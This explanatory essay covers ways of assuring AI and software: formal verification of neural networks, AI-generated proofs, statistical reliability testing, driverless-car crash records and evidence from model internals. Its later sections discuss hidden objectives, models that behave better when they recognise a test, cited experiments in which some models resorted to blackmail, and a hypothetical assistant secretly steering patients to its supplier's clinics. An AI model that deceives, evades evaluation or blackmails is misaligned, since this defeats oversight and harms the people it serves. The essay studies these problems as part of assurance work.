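Even the abstract theorem is a problem for the road-sign classifier, because claiming that it is accurate on real roads requires a description of D, the photographs that real roads produce, and nobody has one. Researchers therefore mostly prove a narrower property about one photograph at a time.

A classifier M is *locally robust* at a photograph x, with radius ε, if M(x′) = M(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those in x by at most ε. Testing cannot settle whether M is robust at x, because there are too many images to check. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if each may go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, there are 3^3072 variants.

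A toy classifier shows how a proof can cover all of them. It looks at two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness from 0 to 10. It has three neurons, the small units of arithmetic that make up a network:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

ReLU is a common function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The classifier outputs "stop sign" when s is greater than 0. For the photograph (6, 4), h₁ is 10, h₂ is 2 and s is 8, so it outputs "stop sign".

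*Interval bound propagation* carries the lowest and highest possible value of each number through the network. For ε = 1 it goes as follows:

1. x₁ lies between 5 and 7, and x₂ between 3 and 5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 8 and 12, and so does h₁.
3. x₁ − x₂ lies between 5 − 5 = 0 and 7 − 3 = 4, and so does h₂.
4. s is at least 8 − 4 = 4 and at most 12 − 0 = 12.

Since s is always positive, the classifier is robust at this photograph with radius 1. Four lines of arithmetic have covered every possible combination of small changes. Larger radii are harder:

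| ε | Range of s from interval bounds | True range of s | Is the classifier robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 12 | 6 to 10 | Yes, and the bounds prove it |
| 3 | −4 to 16 | 2 to 14 | Yes, but the bounds do not prove it |
| 4 | −8 to 18 | 0 to 16 | No |

At ε = 3 the method combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 3, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 9, although no photograph can have both values of x₁. The bounds are still correct, but they are too wide to be useful.

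Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and s = 2x₂, which is at least 2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and s = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 4. So s is positive in both cases. At ε = 4, the same reasoning leads to a counterexample, the photograph (10, 0), where h₁ and h₂ are both 10 and s is 0.

A *complete* verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An *incomplete* one, such as interval bound propagation on its own, may return "unknown". Complete verification takes a lot of computation because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2^300 cases.

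### How far the verifiers have got

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early complete verifier, in 2017. It split a neuron into cases only when necessary. They tested it on 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had under two minutes for each of 186 questions about these networks, and three tools answered them all.

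The main track had 24 sets of questions, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had reported. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which calculates much tighter bounds than interval propagation and splits cases when the bounds are not enough. Its results on some of the sets were:

| Network | Adjustable numbers | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
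|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | 100 to 138 million | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

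A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about the largest network, although some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the questions about vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. The people who set the questions had already cut these transformers down to two or three layers. Qwen2.5-32B, the open language model that Solberg worked with, has more than 200 times as many weights as the largest network in the competition.

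The road-sign results are the most worrying for a carmaker. One of those classifiers was right on 96.45 per cent of its German test photographs. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 questions, and for 36 of them the winning tool found a slightly altered photograph that changed the answer. A classifier can therefore do well in an ordinary accuracy test and still be easy to fool.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes. Trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255, it classified 57.19 per cent of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to such changes for 35.49 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 2 steps, classified 83.54 per cent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to those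 smaller changes for 66.04 per cent.

Verifiers are programs, and they also make mistakes. The organisers recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and the last-placed tool had 955 after a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A false "robust" answer is hard to catch, because the organisers can penalise it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the right answer. For example, the tool that came tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the winner settled 123. The people who set those questions had removed the photographs with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply a proof of each "robust" answer that a separate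 program could check.

### Guarantees from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* avoids looking inside the network. The car adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the classifier gives the top answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change of size less than R can alter the smoothed answer:

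R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible classifier, which outputs "stop sign" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. Moving the photograph a distance r towards the boundary lowers the probability of "stop sign" from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). "Stop sign" remains the most likely output until this probability falls to one half, at r = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other classifier with the same p, the probability after the same move is at least as high.

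In practice nobody knows p exactly. If the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign", an engineer can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which makes R about 1.23. A larger radius would require more copies or more noise, but more noise makes the signs harder to recognise. The car would also have to run the classifier many times on every photograph. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

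A radius of 1.16 is small. In a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly alters each pixel by less than 2 per cent of its range. A sticker that covers 100 pixels and changes each by half the range makes a change of size 5, which is outside the guarantee.

### Why a proof of honesty is out of reach

Suppose the hospital wants a proof that the assistant answering patients' questions is honest. A proof of robustness would not establish this, because an assistant that tells the same lie however a patient words the question is robust. A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the answer would not establish it either.

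The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to this. One of them is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can say that it is one. Its makers turned each sentence and a number of rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space, drew the smallest box around them, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning tool settled every case, and in more than half of them the classifier failed somewhere in the box. Even a successful proof applies only to the box, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it. The proof also covers only the small classifier, so the chatbot that writes the reply could still deny being a machine.

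Proving that an assistant's reply is honest would require a formal definition of honesty. Roughly, an honest assistant does not assert what it takes to be false. Formalizing this means defining what a set of weights takes to be true, and researchers have no agreed way to do that, so even a fast verifier currently has no formal property to check. The claim would also have to cover every conversation the assistant might have.

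The hospital can still prove useful properties of the software around the assistant. If a short program checks every message and blocks any dose that is not in the pharmacy's database, engineers can prove that no such dose reaches a patient through that channel, whatever the assistant's weights are. The proof would not show that the assistant had recommended the right drug.

### Cheaper proofs

For a long time, few projects attempted proof, mainly because it was expensive. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Much of the evidence since then supports this prediction.

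By April 2026, language models had already helped produce several large proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a Microsoft team used them to verify about 50 standard algorithms and data structures in a matter of weeks, with over 100,000 lines of proof. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to produce a 39,000-line proof about a programming language in less than a month. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that tools combining language models with older proof software can prove up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. People had already worked out what those theorems should be, though, and most of the original work was finding the right invariants.

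The largest effort came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, its language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, but length is a poor measure of how much a proof establishes. Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel does exactly what its specification states, which is a much stronger result than proving a set of security properties.

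The same change has occurred in mathematics. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, verifying the proof in Lean took 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that the cost of such work had fallen by a factor of 10,000. This figure is rough, since 17 hours is a time and not a price, but the cost has clearly fallen.

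### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

If proofs are easy to produce, the hard part may be deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in the claim, but an AI-written program gives it some independent support.

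The program is a version of zlib, a compression library that countless systems use. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, who created Lean, describes how Claude rewrote zlib in Lean with little human guidance and proved this theorem, among others, for data of less than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem guarantees that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. Most users want this, but it is an incomplete specification. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem and save no space. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor did not make, such as one from an attacker. Claude's version does compress, and it passed zlib's existing tests, which provided evidence that this theorem alone could not.

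*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the AI-written code. Another Claude agent, which did not know that the code was verified, tested it with more than 105 million inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the program's own Lean code, but it could crash the program with a 156-byte archive file that listed an enormous size for its contents. No theorems covered the part of the program that reads archives. The agent also found a serious memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run.

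The crash clearly resulted from a missing specification. The runtime fault, however, lay in the trusted base, the software that the proof assumed to be correct, so a better theorem about zlib would not have exposed it. Specification is therefore not the only bottleneck, and the trusted base still needs attention, as it did for seL4.

Some things are also much harder to specify than others. Mathematicians usually know what they want to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that people working on Lean's mathematical library had written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone checking a proof of it already had a precise statement to check against. Some software requirements are almost as easy to specify. For example, no program should write outside the memory it owns, and an engineer can apply that rule to one library after another. The hospital's rules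 about leave, cleaning time and emergencies are harder to specify because they exist nowhere else and its staff may disagree about them.

As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. For the scheduler, the slow program could be a few lines that compare every pair of bookings. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) notes that people can leave the proof to the machine and read only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but seL4's abstract specification still ran to thousands of lines.

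Someone does have to look. The agent that repaired the scheduling program badly could have proved this theorem about its work:

For any two different bookings a and b in the same theatre, start(a) ≠ start(b)

The theorem is true of the repaired program, and Lean would accept the proof, but the program would still allow overlapping operations. A surgeon could spot the mistake by reading that line carefully, but checking the proof would not reveal it.

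### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance from programs to AI systems that act in the world. It calls for a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

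For the agent that rebooks operations, the world model might describe how long operations last and how often emergencies arrive. The specification might be that no emergency patient waits more than an hour for a theatre. The verifier might show that a proposed timetable has less than a one in 10,000 chance per week of breaking this rule. If the verifier could check each timetable before the hospital used it, it would not need to analyse the agent's weights.

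The main criticism concerns the world model, and it is Fetzer's objection on a larger scale. The figure of one in 10,000 depends on the assumed rate of emergencies, and a coach crash could make it meaningless. Under the proposal, however, the model needs only the detail that the specification requires, and where there is uncertainty it should allow for more possibilities than will really occur. This caution has a drawback, much as it did for the interval bounds on the toy classifier. If the model allows every operation to last anywhere from 20 minutes to ten hours, the verifier may reject every timetable that the hospital could afford to run.

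An agent that also sends messages to staff is even harder to verify, because its effects depend on how people react, and nobody has a model of those reactions precise enough to use in a proof. "Harm" is also no easier to express in a formula than "honest". These difficulties grow with the range of tasks a system can do, so the proposal is least practical for the general-purpose assistants that people worry about most.

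By late 2026 the verifier had advanced the most, at least for ordinary software, where AI now writes proofs that would once have taken years. There are no comparable results for world models or specifications, and for a general-purpose assistant the idea remains a research programme. The hospital could come close to such a guarantee against double bookings by putting the rule in the scheduling program, proving that the program enforces it, and giving the agent no other way to change the schedule. If the hospital also wants the agent to be fair about whose operation is postponed, the staff would first have to agree on what fairness means.

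## Testing and operating experience

Nobody can prove that the lesion model finds every cancer, because nobody can write a formula for what cancer looks like in a photograph. The hospital can still run the model many times, count the failures, and work out what failure rate the results support. This is practical for a system that is allowed to fail occasionally, but much less practical for one that must almost never fail.

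### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time the hospital uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a worse system would probably have failed during it. With the usual limit of 5 per cent, the condition is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

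n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so:

n ≈ 3/p

To support the claim that the scheduling program mishandles fewer than one booking in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 bookings in a row without a failure. This gives 95 per cent confidence, which means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass such a test at most 5 per cent of the time, not that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. If the program fails during the test, the testers can carry on, but they need a longer run. If p is the claimed maximum failure rate, the total is about 4.7/p bookings with one failure, 6.3/p with two and 7.8/p with three.

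### One failure in a billion hours

Under American aviation guidance, catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical equipment should occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With p at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

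Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believes before the test and updates that belief with the results. For an observer who starts with no view of the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another t hours:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If the future period t is as long as the failure-free period t₀ already observed, the chance of no failure is one half, so a year without failures justifies expecting an even chance of another. An observer may have reason to start with a more favourable view, but the test then contributes little. An observer who expects an even chance of a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have believed much the same before the test.

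A developer's good record does not justify such a strong belief. If a firm's methods have succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of them, the probability that they succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, the chance of failure on the sixth project is therefore one in seven.

In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. With ten copies, which they thought was about the most anyone could afford, the average wait would be 114,155 years.

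Testers can repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the improvement slows because faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed early, and the rest take ever longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini reported that after 40 failures and repairs, a command and control system's total running time on test was 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

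Butler and Finelli also examined writing three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But the programmers may make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini gave one reason for this. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same presumably applies to three lesion models trained on similar photographs.

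Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, showing that it meets Butler and Finelli's airliner target takes about 1.3 years of testing. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time. Somebody also has to check whether each answer was right.

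Both pairs of researchers concluded that nobody could know in advance that such software was safe enough, though neither concluded that it was unsafe. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: relax the requirements or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. At the time, draft British nuclear guidance let designers assume at best one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, so a plant also needed separate protection.

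Aviation authorities asked for good development practice without stating a failure rate for software. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary, a very low rate is required but "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". By contrast, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

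Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although some readers had credited them with one. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and the money available. Fast computers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests, but more of the doubt then concerns the simulator and the software that judges the results. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B, an earlier plant.

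### The driverless car record

Driverless cars offer a test of these calculations, because a fleet can gather experience quickly and there are records of how often people crash. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

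Kalra and Paddock regarded this as a lower bound, since even good cars will be involved in some deaths. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not test-drive cars far enough before sale to demonstrate their safety from fatal crashes.

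Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. Waymo, the company that succeeded Google's project, runs driverless taxis in American cities and reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. That is nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but the total doesn't answer their question because Waymo's published comparison combines deaths and serious injuries in one category.

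| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same areas | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The percentages in the first row imply about three serious crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. With three failures, the formula becomes 7.8/p, so 271 million miles support a claim of fewer than about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, which is about a seventh of the human rate. If the comparison is fair, the record is strong evidence that the vehicles have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

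The comparison involves some judgement. Waymo raised the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82. Waymo also adjusted the figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

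The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile for the cars, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers judged which crashes met that test by reading descriptions of each incident, and according to Carrier Management (2026), only 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged did. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the institute's figure for injury crashes as 81 per cent fewer, close to Waymo's own figure. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles up to December 2024, and Waymo supplied the mileage data for its cars.

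This record is better than Kalra and Paddock's calculations might suggest, but it does not contradict them. Waymo drove these miles while carrying passengers, so it could not have used them as evidence when deciding to start carrying passengers. The company says it uses other methods to judge whether each software version is ready before release, then checks those judgements against the crash record.

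### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that test inputs resemble those in use, that the trials are independent, and that the system stays the same. None of these assumptions is entirely safe for conventional software, and each is harder to justify for machine learning.

A reliability figure belongs to a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Waymo's cities get no appreciable snow, its human benchmark leaves out motorways, and, as Quartz (2026) notes, analysts have pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The 271 million miles therefore offer little support for a claim about Boston in January. An engineer cannot read a trained model to see whether snow would change its answers, so it is hard to decide which differences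 between test and use are harmless. (In Wing's formula, this is the difficulty of describing the unseen part of D.)

Independence fails when test cases share something that affects the result. Suppose a lesion model makes no mistakes on 1,000 photographs. If the results are independent, this supports an error rate below 0.3 per cent. If the photographs show only 250 lesions, four of each, and the model always gives the same answer for the same lesion, there are only 250 independent trials, which support an error rate below 1.2 per cent. The same problem arises with a language model if the testers write 20 questions and generate 50 rewordings of each.

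Shared weights cause a related problem after the test. A thousand driverless cars may run the same model, whereas human drivers differ in their habits and weaknesses. If a city introduces a temporary road sign that the model misreads, every car that passes it may make the same mistake on the same morning. Even an accurate average over past miles gives little warning of this.

Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials restarts whenever the system changes. For a safety-critical program, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time, since there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do. In some large old systems, a further repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Engineers who change one module of a conventional program can often show that the change cannot affect the rest, but further training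 can shift all of a machine-learning model's weights, so a few hundred extra photographs of one rare cancer may alter its answers about common ones.

Waymo's mileage was driven by successive software releases, and the latest has driven only part of it. The total is good evidence about the latest release only if releases do not get worse, which the steady record makes plausible. A strict tester would repeat the 275-million-mile test for each release, but the next release would arrive before the test was finished.

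Testers also need to be able to recognise a failure. A laboratory can determine whether the lesion model was right. To support a claim that the hospital's assistant gives fewer than one dangerous reply in a million, someone would have to check about three million replies and find no dangerous one. Checking that many replies is harder than generating them. If a second model does the checking, its own error rate limits how strong the claim can be.

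### Claims that something is absent

All these calculations assume that a fault has some chance of appearing in the test. Now suppose that training has given the hospital's assistant a *hidden objective*, a goal that its makers neither intended nor know about. It steers patients towards its supplier's private clinics, but only in conversations that look real. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing cannot rule this out. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

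1. Rules for AI increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as a hidden objective.
2. Behavioural tests record only what the model outputs during the tests.
3. A model that has the property but does not show it during tests leaves the same record as a model without it.
4. A record that would be the same in both cases cannot show which of them is true.
5. So behavioural tests cannot verify that the property is absent.

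The first premise is about law, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents but checked only four against the original text. They also accept that a company may satisfy the letter of a law with documents and its own assurances. The rest of the argument does not depend on what any law requires, since a hospital might want the same evidence for its own reasons.

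The third premise matters most. Let q be the chance that a single test exposes the assistant's objective. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula as for failure-free testing. If q is 1 per cent, 300 varied tests will probably expose the objective, but if q is zero, no number of tests will. The argument is therefore sound for a model that would hide its objective perfectly. If the model would sometimes slip, a long series of clean tests is evidence against a hidden objective. But nobody knows q, and the tests cannot measure it unless one of them exposes the objective.

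Seth and Sankarapu do not reject testing in general. They divide claims by whether behaviour alone can settle them:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? |
|---|---|
| Bias or loss of robustness stays within stated limits | Yes |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes |
| The model has no hidden objective | No |
| The model does not deceive | No |

The claim in the second row is the safest. If a model writes working malicious code once, the tester knows that it can. It is harder to show that a model cannot do something, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Seth and Sankarapu treat "narrow capability bounds" as suitable for testing and "bounded catastrophic capability" as unsuitable, but they don't say exactly where one becomes the other. For the first row, tests can show how often a road-sign classifier correctly classifies a sample of darkened pictures, but they are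 much weaker evidence that no small change will fool it. In the verification competition, tools found such changes for 36 of 45 photographs.

One objection is that aviation and medicine manage with tests and structured arguments, without examining anyone's intentions. Seth and Sankarapu reply that aircraft and drugs fail in comparatively well-understood ways, within limits set by physics and chemistry, whereas advanced AI has no known comparable limits. Their reply is fair, though the 1993 papers show that aviation never solved this problem for its own software.

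A more practical objection is that the hospital can often make the assistant's objective matter less. If a separate program removes every clinic not on an approved list, the assistant cannot send patients anywhere else, whatever its objective. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such restrictions limit the risk for as long as they hold, but reply that the rules often require information about the model itself. Even so, the restriction may well be more useful to a hospital than knowing the assistant's objective.

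### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently in tests without an elaborate plan. Test conversations often have telltale features, such as invented company names or a convenient opportunity to misbehave, and training may have linked those features to careful behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu cite 2025 experiments in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models from several companies goals that conflicted with their operators' plans. Some models resorted to blackmail, and models distinguished test settings from real use.

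If models can distinguish tests from real use, a fall in bad behaviour during tests is hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator tests an older and a newer model in a scenario where each could attack someone else's software project. The newer model attacks less often, but it also writes more often that it is in a test.

There are at least two explanations. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may behave better when the text looks like a test. Invented figures show how much the difference could matter:

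| In 100 runs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that mention a test | 10 | 60 |
| Attacks, all in runs that do not mention a test | 30 | 10 |
| Attack rate in runs that do not mention a test | 33% | 25% |

Here the number of attacks falls by two-thirds, but the attack rate among runs with no mention of a test falls only from 33 to 25 per cent. Even this comparison would not be conclusive, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them, and runs in which it mentions a test may differ from the rest in other ways.

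The evaluator could also tell the newer model that the scenario is real and see whether it attacks more often. An increase would support the second explanation, but no increase would be inconclusive, because the model might treat the statement as part of the test.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of actual use. This raises q, but no one can be sure by how much. Cryptographers have shown that, in theory, a model can carry behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. Their result gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

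### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. A model might give the same answers with or without a hidden objective but have different activations. Under their proposal, companies would supply three kinds of evidence, which an outside body would reproduce on protected hardware.

To build a *linear probe*, researchers collect activations from many honest and many deceptive replies. They then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum tends to be high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones. In *activation patching*, researchers remove or replace the activations of one part of the model and see whether the behaviour changes, which helps to show whether that part causes it. Researchers can also compare the model before and after safety training. If the training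 produced the mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the mechanism should be present only afterwards.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. A hospital that used such a probe to monitor its assistant would still get mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, a million replies would contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Reviewers could still find it useful, since reading 10,000 replies is much easier than reading a million.

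The accuracy figure is also a test result and depends on the same assumptions as any other. Researchers can label a reply as deceptive only if they know it is, usually because they set up the deception. A probe that works on these examples may miss a kind of deception that nobody staged. The probe improves on a behavioural test if deception leaves similar traces in staged and real cases, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

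Seth and Sankarapu also cite an exercise in which teams tried to find an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. This is encouraging, but the successful teams had more information as well as better tools, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed.

Other methods have had disappointing results. A single neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, which is called *superposition*, so researchers have trained *sparse autoencoders* to separate the activations into more meaningful features. In several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite, the autoencoders did worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and in one they did no better than random baselines. Another study found that adjusting such features was a fragile way to change a model's behaviour.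 Google DeepMind's researchers have shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more limited methods.

A company could also train its model to pass the test. The probe might then detect a signal in the model while the behaviour depends on something else. Seth and Sankarapu rely on agreement among their three kinds of evidence to make this harder. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, and all three methods may start from the same researchers' idea of what to look for.

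Model size also limits the proposal for now. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small patching experiments are feasible on protected hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that full patching is not feasible for models with 405 billion or more. They therefore propose a voluntary trial, and say that if outsiders cannot reproduce the evidence, governments should ask companies to support narrower claims.

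The trial would not directly address the claims that prompted it. A company would have to claim that its model reliably does something in a given setting, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, and the outside body would need examples to judge whether the claim is true. Agreement between the model's refusals and its activations would strengthen the claim. But an assessor who has never considered that an assistant might steer patients towards its supplier's clinics would have no examples of this to train the probe on.

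## Assurance cases

A hospital can test its lesion model, compare the hash of its weights with the published hash, and prove that its booking program never loses a patient. Each result supports a narrow claim, but none alone shows that the hospital can safely let the model decide which patients see a dermatologist first. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links such a claim to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the claim is about safety.

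Evidence needs an argument partly because the pieces may not fit together. The proof might assume that the model always answers before the clinic books the patient, while the engineers who tested the model never measured how long it takes to answer. An argument also helps outsiders judge the evidence. Kelly (2011) pointed out that regulators know less about products than the developers do, and that it is hard to judge whether evidence is complete when it is scattered and the reasoning is implicit.

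### Accidents, regulation and Toulmin

Safety cases spread after a series of British disasters. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces them to the fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The recommendations that followed included a duty to argue explicitly that a system was safe.

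Before then, regulators mostly wrote detailed codes and companies showed that they had followed them. Kelly (2003) described a marked shift in Europe towards making developers and operators argue for the safety of their own systems. A code is easier to inspect, but the reasons behind its rules tend to get lost. A company can also comply with a code written for older machinery without asking whether it covers new machinery.

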